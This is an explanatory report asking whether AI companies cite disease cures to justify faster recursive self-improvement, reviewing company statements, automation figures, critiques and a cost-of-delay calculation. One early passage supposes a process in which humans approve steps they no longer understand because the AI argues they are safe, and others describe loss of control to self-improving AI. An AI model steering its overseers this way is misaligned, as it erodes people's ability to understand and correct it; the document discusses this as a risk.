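# Do AI companies use promises such as curing disease to justify faster recursive self-improvement?

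## What self-improvement means and what would count as justifying it

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) often say that it will cure cancer and other diseases. Several are also giving their AI models a growing share of the work of building the next models. Critics accuse the companies of using the promised cures to excuse recklessly speeding up AI development. This charge is hard to judge, partly because the companies do not agree on what "self-improvement" means, and partly because a hopeful prediction about medicine is not in itself a justification for going faster.

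The charge mostly concerns frontier companies, which develop the most capable models. The best known are Anthropic (which makes Claude), OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT) and Google DeepMind.

### Recursive self-improvement

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) means AI systems building better AI systems, which are then better at building the next ones, so the gains can compound. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, the computer scientist Conitzer (2026) traces the idea back at least to 1965, when I. J. Good wrote that an "ultraintelligent machine" could design even better machines and so set off an "intelligence explosion". The idea remained theoretical for over half a century.

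The phrase "recursive self-improvement" now covers two different situations. In AI-assisted research, which is happening now, AI does much of the coding and runs many of the experiments, while people set goals and judge results. In full self-improvement, AI designs and trains its successor with no human doing or directing the work.

AI companies use "recursive self-improvement" (RSI) in different senses. The Associated Press reported in September 2026 that some count any feedback from AI into the making of models, while others mean only a fully autonomous process (*Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?*, ABC News, 2026). Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) uses the stricter sense, defining the term as a system that designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously, and adds that "we are not there yet". In a September post, OpenAI describes "full RSI"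 as an endpoint and refers to its own "progress toward RSI" in the meantime. Willison (2026) noted on his blog that the post never spells out the acronym. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), avoids the phrase and defines "AI R&D automation" as any use of AI that speeds up AI research and development, which means it has been going on for years.

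Some cases fall in between. At an AI safety meeting in October 2026, Conitzer's working group had to decide under what conditions it would make sense to go ahead with RSI, and soon found that it first had to define RSI. If an AI does everything except supply more hardware and approve each proposed step, which people do, then humans still formally direct the process. But Conitzer points out that they may stop understanding what they approve, and let the process continue because the AI argues that it is safe. The line between the two situations is therefore less firm than the definitions suggest, and a company could move most of the way from one to the other while people still approve every step.

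An executive who says that self-improvement will bring cures might be talking about the coding agents that the company's engineers already use, or about a process that nobody has yet run.

### How far automation has gone

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has reported full self-improvement. Both have published figures on how much of their research AI now does, but all of these figures require careful interpretation.

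The most quoted measure is the share of code that AI writes. As of May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from a low single-digit percentage before the company released its coding agent in February 2025. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the real productivity gain, since lines of code measure quantity and not quality. A post from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had made a similar point in October 2025. Its author guessed that even if AI wrote 90% of the code, engineers might be less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to produce a lot of very low-value code.

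The code share also overstates the speed-up because the parts of a process that have not sped up limit the pace of the whole, which computer scientists call Amdahl's law. If writing code takes half of an engineer's week and AI reduces that time to zero, the engineer gets through the work at most twice as fast. Anthropic has already run into this limit, as its staff now produce code faster than people can review it.

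Anthropic gave a broader measure in September 2026, when it announced that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's model research and development, up from less than 1% six months earlier. According to ABC News' *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version* (2026), "leads" means that Claude can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while people supervise. About 90% of the work meets at least the lower grade of "collaboration", in which Claude handles large chunks under close human direction. Claude does none of the work fully autonomously.

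The main weakness of the 26% is that Claude models assessed Claude's own role in the work. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) that Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from internal work records, Slack messages and other documents of July 2026, and sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude then looked into how staff carried out these tasks and how much AI took part, and a separate Claude model graded each task on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. Anthropic said in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it would bring in outside evaluators to monitor such numbers.

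There is some outside evidence on the pace of progress, which matters most. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 investigating whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that Anthropic was improving its models at roughly twice its earlier pace, and that METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. The estimate of the pace is uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks. It falls to 1.4 when the comparison includes models from other companies, and much of it rests on tasks with clear answers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of what the evaluators found informative, so readers cannot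 check the most important evidence.

Consistent with this picture, Anthropic wrote in early November in its prospectus, the document describing its business and risks ahead of a public share sale, that it "may imminently meet" a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Ajeya Cotra explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that progress must run at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and that AI, as opposed to extra computing power, must be a plausible cause. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed with the company that the catastrophic risks from its mid-July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had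 passed the company's early warning threshold.

OpenAI describes its progress in terms of job titles. Its post *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026) says that the company has reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which it defines as a system that works "under human direction" on clearly specified research tasks, some of which would take a skilled person a few days. OpenAI both chose this definition and measured its own progress against it. The human direction was often substantive, since over the previous six months people had to step in at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the agents completed successfully. The same post reports that the agents worked 3.1 workdays for every workday of human labour. The figure covers the work that OpenAI hands over to agents, and eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* warns against reading it as the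 number of researchers the agents could replace.

OpenAI published a second *Research acceleration* post (2026) in November, and *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that, by the company's count, its agents now complete 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without human help. Results varied widely by type of task. The agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of tasks that involved writing inference code, the software that runs a finished model. The 46% figure also covers only tasks that researchers chose to delegate, and they presumably delegate what they expect an agent to manage.

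OpenAI's next goal is an automated AI "researcher" by March 2028. Even if OpenAI meets that goal, the result might not be full self-improvement, because the company describes a researcher that works "under human supervision".

People who fear recursive self-improvement worry first about speed. AI works much faster than people do, so research accelerates as AI takes over more of it. The physicist Anthony Aguirre, who heads the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, told the Associated Press that pursuing it is "probably the worst idea in the history of humanity". The process could lead to superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work, and small faults in today's models might compound as each model builds the next, until people lose control. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also set out the dangers of the acceleration in September, as Kahn (2026)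 reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*. Doubters answer that faster coding is not the same as new ideas. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, said that attempts to have models train and improve other models had brought minor gains and no big creative leaps. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa called Anthropic's evidence a sign of a helpful technology and not of "a great leap". Both men spoke before METR published its estimate, and that estimate weakens the view that nothing unusual is happening. It does not refute the doubt about AI's judgment, because Anthropic also reports large gaps in Claude's ability to choose which problems are worth working on, and allows that scaling may never close them.

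### Companies with a legal duty to the public

Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation, and OpenAI's for-profit business became one in October 2025, under the control of the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation. This legal form bears on any promise of public good the companies make, because Delaware law requires the directors of such a for-profit company to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of other people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the public benefit stated in its charter. Meta and Google DeepMind's parent, Alphabet, are ordinary corporations. Elon Musk's xAI started with a similar status in Nevada and dropped it in 2024.

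Both companies describe their stated benefits broadly, as benefit to humanity, and neither has bound itself to cure anything. Still, when the head of a public benefit corporation talks about ending a disease, that goal relates to a benefit the directors have a legal duty to consider, whoever may be able to enforce it. Directors of an ordinary corporation don't have that duty.

### Three kinds of statement

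It would be unfair to treat everything executives say about AI and disease as an excuse for developing AI faster. Three invented statements show the differences.

- "Within ten years, AI will help doctors cure most cancers." This is a promise alone. The speaker predicts cures and says nothing about pace or self-improvement.
- "We are teaching our models to do AI research because smarter models are our best hope of curing cancer." This is a reason to build. The speaker gives cures as a reason for making more powerful or self-improving AI.
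- "If the government makes us pause for a year, patients will die whom next year's AI could have saved." This is a reason against delay. The speaker gives cures as a reason not to slow down or regulate.

A statement counts as a justification only if it gives a reason to build AI or a reason not to delay it. A bare prediction that AI will cure diseases doesn't favour one course over another. Someone can believe it and also want a ten-year moratorium on larger models, perhaps so that the cures arrive in a world that is still under human control. Critics who collect promises of cures as proof of the charge therefore still need to show that the promises were used as reasons to build or not to delay.

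A company can also have a reason to build something without having a reason to build it quickly. OpenAI draws this distinction in its September post. It lists what it hopes for from automated research, including models that "directly enhance human welfare", cheaper access to advanced intelligence and help with safety. It calls these reasons to develop the capability, but says they do not make rapid RSI "necessarily an outcome we should pursue". The list doesn't mention cures specifically, so it would support the charge only weakly. For the full charge to hold, a company has to use cures to justify self-improvement or speed.

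Some statements will be hard to classify. A speaker can promise cures in one paragraph and argue against regulation in the next, leaving the audience to connect the two. Whether the promise counts as a justification then depends on the context, especially on whether someone had just asked about slowing down.

The speaker's motive is a separate question for every kind of statement. Scientific American noted that Anthropic published its June warning about self-improvement, along with its proposal for an option to slow down, days after confidentially filing to sell shares to the public. Sceptics took such announcements for business strategy. The timing cannot show that the warning was insincere. Conitzer thinks some scepticism about company claims is healthy, but has the impression that many of the employees who raise the alarm are entirely sincere, and wonders whether any company would choose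 to advertise how much damage its product can do.

A chief executive may sincerely believe that AI will end Alzheimer's disease, and stating that belief may also help the company raise money, recruit scientists and calm legislators. The speaker's motive (what they believe and want) and the statement's function (what it does for the company) require different evidence. Internal messages would be evidence of motive, as would a decision that cost the company money for the sake of patients. Evidence of function would include who heard the promise, what they were deciding at the time, and whether the company cited it when somebody proposed a limit.

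## What the companies have said about cures and speed

The leaders of all the best-known AI companies have promised medical progress, and most of those companies are also automating their own research. The leaders rarely connect the two as clearly as the news coverage suggests. In an Associated Press report that ABC News carried in September 2026, unnamed "tech company executives" say that self-improvement could bring advances in science and medicine. Executives' essays and interviews show who has made this claim and how much each of them claimed.

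### OpenAI

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, used to sound wary of recursive self-improvement. He told the journalist Nate Silver that the possibility was "really scary" and that OpenAI wasn't pursuing it, according to a footnote in Silver's book *On the Edge* (2024), for which Silver interviewed him. The forum post *Sam Altman apparently claims OpenAI doesn’t plan to do recursive self improvement* quotes the footnote.

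The tone had changed by June 2025, when Altman wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* that perhaps nothing about advanced AI matters as much as its use for "faster AI research". He described current tools as "a larval version of recursive self-improvement" and said progress would look different if researchers could do a decade's work in a year or a month. The essay hardly mentions cures. Altman notes near the beginning that people still die of disease. Later, to show how quickly wonders become routine, he remarks that people who marvel at an AI's life-saving diagnosis soon start wondering when it will develop the cures. He expects faster science to improve life enormously, so a reader could conclude that self-improvement is worth having for the sake of medicine. But Altman promises these benefits without using them to justify self-improvement.

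Altman has used cures more directly to argue for computing power. In January 2025, at the White House, OpenAI and its partners launched Stargate, a plan to spend $500 billion on American data centres. Altman predicted at the launch that AI would lead to cures at an unprecedented rate. Larry Ellison, whose company Oracle was a partner, said AI could help produce personalised cancer vaccines in about 48 hours. Both men were explaining to the public what an enormous building project was for, so their predictions also count as reasons to build, though loose ones. OpenAI's written announcement put American leadership in AI, jobs and economic growth first.

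Altman made the argument explicitly in *Abundant Intelligence*, a post from September 2025. He suggested that with 10 gigawatts of computing power (about the output of ten nuclear reactors), AI could "maybe" work out how to cure cancer, or it could tutor every student on earth. With too little computing power, somebody would have to pick one, and "no one wants to make that choice, so let's go build". He also wanted to build fast, and described a factory that would produce a gigawatt of new AI infrastructure every week.

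Altman is arguing for building more computing capacity, not for self-improvement, although he says that part of the capacity would go to training better models. His argument is quite thin. He gives no reason to think that 10 gigawatts is the right amount, or that computing power is what cancer research lacks. The choice between curing cancer and universal tutoring would probably be easy for anyone who had to make it, and the post doesn't reserve any of the new capacity for cancer. At the end, Altman calls more compute "the literal key to increasing revenue". A data centre can serve both patients and shareholders, but he says "maybe" only about the benefit to patients.

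OpenAI's September 2026 statements are much more careful. In one post, OpenAI declines to make rapid self-improvement a goal and says any decision to go ahead should depend on whether people can stay in control and on "informed democratic choices". Its appeal to human welfare is therefore a weak reason to build, and not a reason to build faster.

On the same day, OpenAI's chief scientist published a longer and more worried essay, *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026). Pachocki writes that the company directs its research towards self-improvement because "it is the only way to remain at the frontier". The best argument Pachocki sees for quickly training much smarter models is defence against the dangers of other AI, such as agents that can break into almost any computer system. New therapies appear near the end, in a paragraph on what aligned AI, which tries to do the right thing by human standards,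 might do later. Pachocki does not use them to argue for speed, and adds that most of the attention should go to the next few years, when the danger is greatest.

Pachocki also writes in the essay that OpenAI thinks it could make its models better at mathematics research specifically, but has chosen not to focus on this because self-improvement and automated safety research seem more urgent. The company has therefore passed over at least one direct route to scientific results in favour of improving its own models, although mathematics isn't medicine and OpenAI may well expect a stronger general model to help both. Its published goals have a similar order. TechRadar summarised them as an automated AI researcher, a faster economy and a personal AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can) for everyone. In his version of the list,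 Pachocki includes the benefits of scientific progress in the second goal and calls the first "by far the most urgent".

Over about two years, OpenAI went from telling an interviewer that it wasn't pursuing self-improvement to organising its research around it. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, explains the present course by citing competition and safety, and doesn't mention the hope of cures.

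### Anthropic

Anthropic has linked self-improvement to medicine more directly than OpenAI has in any of its publications. *When AI builds itself* says that AI able to build itself could bring "enormous good for the world in science, healthcare, and beyond". The next sentence warns that full self-improvement might also make humans more likely to lose control.

A critic could fairly call this an argument for building self-improving AI, since it names healthcare as a benefit of the process that worries people. Further on, Anthropic says it expects an AI that can do AI research to have skills that carry over to other sciences. It adds that self-improvement could deliver many of the benefits described in *Machines of Loving Grace*, the 2024 essay in which its chief executive, Dario Amodei, imagined the defeat of most diseases.

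But Anthropic doesn't go on to recommend self-improvement. It says that slowing down would probably be good if it could be done effectively, and that it would expect to slow or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. A company using healthcare to justify speed would be unlikely to write that. The sentence about healthcare is best read only as a promise, even though self-improvement is supposed to deliver what it promises.

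Anthropic says it keeps going because everyone might end up less safe if it stopped and less cautious developers caught up. It says a single company could pause immediately, but that this would mostly change who is in the lead. Anthropic doesn't mention patients in this part of its argument.

### Google DeepMind

In April 2025, CBS News reported that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, believed the end of disease could be within reach in the next decade. He said that designing one drug takes about ten years and billions of dollars, and that AI might cut the time to months or even weeks. Fortune reported in February 2026 that he thought moving the work from laboratories to computer simulation could make drug discovery "1,000 times more efficient".

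These are only promises. Hassabis was talking about AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, and Isomorphic Labs, the drug company that Google spun off to use it. Neither needs an AI that designs its own successor. If specialised tools like these cure most diseases, that will be a strong argument for building such tools, but it will do little to strengthen the case for self-improvement.

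Hassabis spoke about self-improvement on a different occasion, at Davos in January 2026, when he said that Google was exploring whether models can "continue to learn out in the wild" after training. Axios' *Models that improve on their own are AI's next big thing* (2026) classes this as recursive self-improvement, though a model that keeps learning isn't necessarily building a better model.

In April 2025, DeepMind's safety researchers published *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, which opens by setting the "transformative benefits" of AGI against its "significant risks". They find it plausible that automated research could accelerate itself, and they treat that as a safety problem because people would have less time to react. They don't use the benefits to argue for developing AGI sooner.

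### xAI

Elon Musk, who founded xAI, is much less troubled by the prospect. On 11 March 2026, Peter Diamandis, an entrepreneur and podcast host, asked him how far self-improvement had come (transcript in Moonshots with Peter Diamandis, *Optimus 3 Is Coming, Recursive Self-Improvement Is Already Here, and the Singularity*, 2026). Musk answered that humans were "gradually getting less and less in the loop", that each model builds the next one, and that full automation might arrive by the end of 2026 and no later than 2027. Asked whether a sudden acceleration would follow, he replied, "We're in the hard takeoff."

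In the same conversation, Musk predicted that everyone on Earth would get better medical care than the richest person has today, provided by dexterous humanoid robots. He also hoped that AI would solve back pain. He offered the medical care as a reason for optimism, not as a reason to take people out of the loop. In January, Fortune (2026) had reported a similar remark he made to Diamandis, that people are "pre-programmed to die" and would live longer if somebody changed the program. In these remarks, Musk promised medical benefits but did not use them to argue for faster recursive self-improvement.

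Musk justifies speed on competitive grounds. "If you are moving faster, you will be the leader," he told xAI's staff in February, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Restructures xAI’s Teams After Co-Founders Depart* (2026).

### Meta

Mark Zuckerberg comes closer to using cures as an argument against restraint. In Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, a manifesto of 10 August 2026, he recalls setting out with Priscilla Chan to help scientists cure or prevent all diseases this century, and says he now expects this to be possible "much sooner" thanks to AI. He lists this among the ways Meta is building "personal superintelligence", although Biohub, which does the biology, belongs to the couple's philanthropy and not to Meta. In this passage, Zuckerberg promises faster cures but does not use that promise to argue against restraint.

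Zuckerberg goes further in a later passage on limiting what AI models can do in biology. Some people want such limits because a system that helps to design drugs might also help somebody to design a weapon. Zuckerberg describes this as weighing progress towards "curing cancer and other diseases" against possible new dangers, and says that ideally one would speed up science while reducing the risks. In the long run, Zuckerberg writes, the answer is to "accelerate scientific progress, not slow it down". This is an argument against delay, since it implies that restrictions could put a cure for cancer at risk. The argument is mild, because Zuckerberg still wants companies to reduce biological risks in their models and says that the strategy should change if examples of harm begin to appear.

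Zuckerberg makes a separate case for self-improvement that doesn't mention disease. He argues that once AI can improve itself, any company that doesn't give the process a substantial amount of computing power "will inherently fall behind". A self-improving system might learn to get 100 times more intelligence out of each gigawatt, and could then outweigh all other systems combined while running on a fraction of the world's hardware. He proposes that Meta and others build enough computing capacity to devote what they need to self-improvement to keep up, while leaving the large majority under people's direction. This argument, like most of the manifesto, is about who holds power. The 6,542-word manifesto uses the word "cancer" once, while PPC Land counted 23 uses of "balance of power".

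### Recursive

The clearest use of cures to justify self-improvement comes from Recursive Superintelligence, a much smaller company usually called Recursive. Its purpose is to build AI that improves itself, and it has raised $650 million at a valuation of $4.65 billion. One of its founders, the computer scientist Jeff Clune, wrote an essay for people who ask how anyone could do such work given the dangers.

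In *Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks*, Clune gives three reasons. The first is the benefits, which Clune thinks outweigh the risks. Clune begins with parents saying goodbye to children dying of leukaemia and people watching their own parents decline into Alzheimer's, then writes that superintelligence "could give us the ability to cure all diseases", along with abundance, education and a less damaged planet. The second reason is that self-improving AI is inevitable, so people who care about safety should be among those who build it. The third is that self-improvement can make AI safer, for instance by automatically finding and patching a model's weaknesses.

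This is a reason to build in the full sense, and it explicitly concerns self-improvement. It is also an honest way to argue, because someone who believes a technology would end most disease has a very serious reason to work on it, and it would be odd not to say so.

The first two reasons don't fit together easily, though. If humanity will make self-improving AI whatever Clune does, then any cures will arrive without Clune too. They can justify founding Recursive only if the company brings them sooner or makes a good outcome more likely. Clune relies on the second possibility and promises to make the technology as safe and beneficial as possible. So the cures explain why Clune finds the goal attractive, but much of the justification for taking part is the claim about safety. Clune doesn't estimate the benefits or the risks, and doesn't say that the work should go faster or that a pause would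 be wrong.

Recursive's chief executive, Richard Socher, argued against a pause in December 2026. *Richard Socher's startup is teaching AI to build itself* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports his three reasons for thinking the fears overblown. He said that robots need supply chains and can't multiply out of nothing, that companies will switch off an AI that behaves badly because it loses them money, and that a general pause would mainly help whoever is ahead. He also said that other countries wouldn't slow down until they were in the lead. None of the three reasons is about medicine. Recursive's investors come a little closer to Clune. GV, the venture firm that co-led the funding and stands to gain if others believe its claims, writes in *Recursive Superintelligence* of algorithms that "drive endless scientific discovery".

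### The other reasons for speed

Companies give many reasons for going fast besides curing disease. The most common of these is rivalry with other companies, which Musk, Pachocki and Zuckerberg all cite. Zuckerberg thinks even a two-month lead is "incredibly valuable" because competitors copy new ideas within months.

The companies also cite rivalry between countries as a reason for speed. Zuckerberg warns that a policy which slows American releases "even by a month" could let foreign models get ahead, and names China when complaining about how slowly the United States builds infrastructure. OpenAI usually makes the argument about construction. In a September 2025 policy paper, OpenAI (2025) argued that American permitting rules let other countries build factories at a scale and speed that the US can't match, and promised jobs and a stronger supply chain if this changed. In *Building the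 compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age*, OpenAI makes the broader claim that the countries and companies that can build computing capacity "will help shape the future of AI".

Clune's second reason is that self-improvement is inevitable. Pachocki partly agrees, calling it the natural result of continued progress, but insists that people still have to make "a conscious choice" about how to proceed. OpenAI and Clune also cite safety, since they expect automated research to help make AI safe. Pachocki points out that some of the best safety techniques came out of work on more capable models. Anthropic's safety argument is that careful developers need to stay at the frontier.

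OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* (2026) makes new data centres depend on "credible demand" from customers and considers how quickly the capacity becomes productive. This justification is much more ordinary than the one in Altman's 2025 post, and it probably describes more accurately how a company decides what to build.

Most of these arguments would reach the same conclusion if they didn't mention cures. Removing cures would not affect Zuckerberg's case for self-improvement, Pachocki's case for speed, Anthropic's reason for not stopping alone, or Socher's objections to a pause. Clune would lose the first and most moving of his three reasons, but the other two would still support the same work. Only Altman's remark about 10 gigawatts would be much weaker, because it would have to rely on tutoring.

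Promises of cures still matter, even if companies rely on them only a little today. Rivalry is a reason for one company or country not to slow down alone. If every serious developer agreed to slow down and could check that the others were doing it, most of that reason would disappear. So would the argument that development is inevitable, and there would be less need for defence because there would be fewer dangerous new systems to defend against. Socher's complaint that the leaders would stay in the lead would remain, but people outside the race have little reason to care about that. Sick people would still be waiting for treatment, so anyone opposing a worldwide slowdown that actually worked would have to rely heavily on benefits such as cures.

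### Do the companies share a script?

Some critics would say that sorting sentences in this way misses how a hopeful essay can make AI development seem necessary without arguing for it. The most developed version of this argument is in Barkett's *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026). Barkett, of Columbia University, closely compares two essays from autumn 2024, Altman's *The Intelligence Age* and Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*. The paper treats them as attempts to create a "sociotechnical imaginary", a term from the social study of science for a shared public vision of the good future that technology will bring.

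Altman's essay is about a thousand words long and reads like prophecy, while Amodei's runs to about ten thousand and reads more like science. Barkett nevertheless finds the same four moves in both:

- The author disowns the role of prophet and then takes it up. Amodei worries that AI companies which praise their technology can "come off like propagandists", and goes on to predict the end of most cancer and a doubled human lifespan.
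- The author presents AI as the next stage of history. Altman goes from the Stone Age to the Intelligence Age in two sentences, and sums up years of contested research and investment as "deep learning worked".
- The author admits a risk, and the optimism carries on as before.
- The company becomes essential to the future without appearing as a business. Neither essay discusses revenue, investors or competitors.

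Barkett doesn't accuse either man of bad faith. As rivals, they have good commercial reasons to sound different, so Barkett takes the similarity as a sign that their position pushes them towards this kind of story. If that's right, a chief executive's promise to cure cancer could be entirely sincere and still strengthen the company's authority.

The part of Barkett's paper most relevant to cures is the "humanitarian pivot", in which an author says that not going ahead would mean continued suffering among the world's most vulnerable people. Critics then have to explain why they would allow it. This is very close to the charge that companies use cures to justify speed, but it is also where Barkett gives the least evidence. The paper lists five ways in which the essays make the companies seem indispensable, and its close reading covers only the first three. The humanitarian pivot is the fifth,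 which Barkett says works "more diffusely" across the texts.

The evidence has other limits, most of which Barkett acknowledges. Two essays make a small sample. Imitation or shared market pressure could explain part of the resemblance, and the method can't show whether readers were persuaded. The theory may also explain too much, since an author who admits a risk and an author who ignores it could both count as examples. To guard against this, Barkett proposes that a real concession should narrow the claims that follow or open up a real alternative.

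Barkett suggests trying the analysis on other companies. Zuckerberg's manifesto clearly contains the second and third moves. He writes that the arc of civilisation "has bent towards" giving people more power, and he proposes the same solution, a balance of power, to nearly every risk he discusses. The fourth move fits only in part, because it leaves the company's importance implicit, whereas Zuckerberg says outright that the future will favour individuals if Meta's principles lead. He is less open about Meta's business, mentioning the sale of extra computing power by auction but, as PPC Land noticed, never advertising, which brought in $59.36 billion in a single quarter.

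Altman's later essays are mixed evidence. *The Gentle Singularity* repeatedly presents AI progress as inevitable, beginning with its announcement that "the takeoff has started". But *Abundant Intelligence* ends by openly discussing revenue, which the fourth move is supposed to hide.

This reading fits the companies' statements from 2026 least well. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes three possible futures, including one in which progress stalls, and says that the world should have the option to pause. OpenAI refuses to treat rapid self-improvement as a goal. Pachocki thinks that no company has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. These concessions pass Barkett's test because they lead to different recommendations. Barkett could reply that all three come from companies that are still pressing on with the work, and that publishing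 doubts is another way to look like the right people to be in charge. If so, no statement could count against the theory, and the evidence would have to come from what the companies do.

Barkett's analysis describes the optimistic essays of 2024 and 2025 fairly well, and it helps explain how a promise alone can partly take the place of an argument. But it doesn't show that the companies use promises of cures to defend faster self-improvement in particular.

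### The statements by date

| Speaker | Date | Claim | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman, at the Stargate launch | January 2025 | AI will lead to cures at an unprecedented rate | Reason to build (data centres) |
| Hassabis, on CBS News | April 2025 | The end of disease could be within reach in a decade | Promise alone |
| Altman | June 2025 | AI already speeds up AI research; cures only in passing | Promise alone |
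| Altman | September 2025 | 10 gigawatts might cure cancer, "so let's go build" | Reason to build (data centres) |
| Musk, on Moonshots with Peter Diamandis | March 2026 | Everyone will have better care than the richest person has now | Promise alone |
| Anthropic | June 2026 | AI that builds itself could do enormous good in healthcare | Promise alone, tied to self-improvement |
| Zuckerberg, for Meta | August 2026 | Curing or preventing all diseases will be possible much sooner | Promise alone |
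| Zuckerberg, for Meta | August 2026 | The answer to risks from science is faster science | Reason against delay (mild) |
| OpenAI | September 2026 | Automated research can improve welfare, but rapid self-improvement isn't necessarily a goal | Reason to build (weak) |
| Pachocki | September 2026 | Aligned AI could later develop new therapies | Promise alone |
| Clune | Undated | Superintelligence could cure all diseases, which helps to justify self-improving AI | Reason to build |
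| Socher, in Lichtenberg | December 2026 | A pause would mainly help the current leaders | Against delay, but not because of cures |

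## The argument that delay costs lives

The cost-of-delay argument holds that with each year of slower AI progress, people die whom its cures would have saved. Among the company leaders, Zuckerberg has come closest to making this argument, though mildly. The investor Marc Andreessen (2023) put it most bluntly in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, writing that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" and that letting people die by preventing the AI that would have saved them is "a form of murder".

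The argument needs four premises:

1. More capable AI will produce cures that would otherwise come later or never.
2. Slowing AI down by a year would delay those cures by about a year.
3. The cures would have reached people who die in the meantime.
4. Nothing gained by the delay is worth more than those lives.

To defend self-improvement in particular, one also has to assume that specialised medical tools wouldn't deliver the cures just as soon.

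Andreessen's word "murder" adds the claim that preventing a rescue is as bad as killing. The argument against delay doesn't depend on that claim, because a preventable death is a loss even if nobody is guilty of it. But anyone weighing a delay has to count what it might gain as well as the deaths it might cause, and in this passage Andreessen assumes it would gain nothing. Fortune (2023) replied by asking about the lives that AI could end. It also asked whether anyone was seriously calling for a slowdown of AI in science and medicine, which is a fair question, since a pause on training ever more powerful general models could leave tools like AlphaFold alone.

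Even critics take the argument seriously. In the Center for Humane Technology's *Why superintelligence won't cure cancer*, Tristan Harris, whose mother died of cancer in 2018, says that if AI can cure the disease, anyone who wants to slow it down is "essentially letting people die". Supporters of faster development call the people who die because of such delays the "invisible graveyard". Harris then questions whether AI can deliver the cure.

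### A simple calculation

Suppose that waiting T years lowers the chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone by Δp. Let N be the number of people alive, d the number who die each year, and c the share of those deaths that earlier AI would avert. Waiting then saves lives in expectation if

Δp × N > c × d × T

The left side is the expected number of lives saved by making AI safer, and the right side is the number of people who die waiting for cures. About 8.2 billion people are alive, and about 60 million die each year. If earlier AI would prevent all of those deaths (c = 1), a one-year delay saves as many lives as it loses when it lowers the risk by about 0.7 percentage points, for example from 10% to 9.3%. If earlier AI would prevent a tenth of them, the required reduction is about 0.07 points.

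Cancer kills almost 10 million people a year, so a perfect cure that reached every patient at once would make c about one-sixth. The table shows how many percentage points the risk must fall for waiting to break even.

| Deaths that earlier AI would avert | 1 year's delay | 5 years' delay | 10 years' delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| All (c = 1) | 0.73 | 3.7 | 7.3 |
| All cancer deaths (c = 1/6) | 0.12 | 0.61 | 1.2 |
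| One in ten (c = 0.1) | 0.07 | 0.37 | 0.73 |

Someone who puts the risk of extinction at 10%, and thinks delaying AI for a year of safety work would remove a tenth of that risk, should favor the delay even if AI would otherwise immediately end all death. Someone who puts the whole risk at 0.1% should favor it only if c is fairly small, because removing all of that risk would save only 8 million lives in expectation. So people who agree on the ethics can still disagree about a pause because they estimate Δp and c differently. In practice, c would probably start far below 1, since new treatments need trials and then have to reach patients.

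The calculation gives every death equal weight. Counting years of life instead lowers the break-even point, because a catastrophe would kill people of all ages, while most people who die in an ordinary year are old. If the average victim of a catastrophe would lose 40 years and the average patient saved by a cure would gain ten, the break-even point for c = 1 falls from 0.73 to 0.18 points.

If AI could end ageing and give each person it saved many centuries of life, the break-even point would shift back towards speed, but only to its original value of about 0.7. A catastrophe would take those centuries from everybody, so both sides of the inequality grow by the same factor. Very long lives therefore strengthen the case against a short delay much less than they might seem to.

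The inequality leaves out harms that don't kill, such as a permanent loss of control to AI or to a dictator who controls it. It also leaves out the possibility that advanced AI would protect people from other dangers, such as engineered pandemics. In that case, waiting would do more harm.

### Counting people who do not yet exist

In *Astronomical Waste*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) estimated how many people could live around the stars of the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own. He calculated that even if they were all biological humans, with about ten billion around each star, every second of delay in settling the supercluster would forgo more than ten trillion potential lives.

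Bostrom nevertheless concludes that reducing the risk of extinction matters more than speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades would lose only a tiny fraction of the possible future, while extinction would lose all of it. He calculates that, for a utilitarian who counts every possible life equally, lowering the risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. In the inequality, counting every possible life makes the number at stake in a catastrophe so large that almost any real gain in safety justifies waiting.

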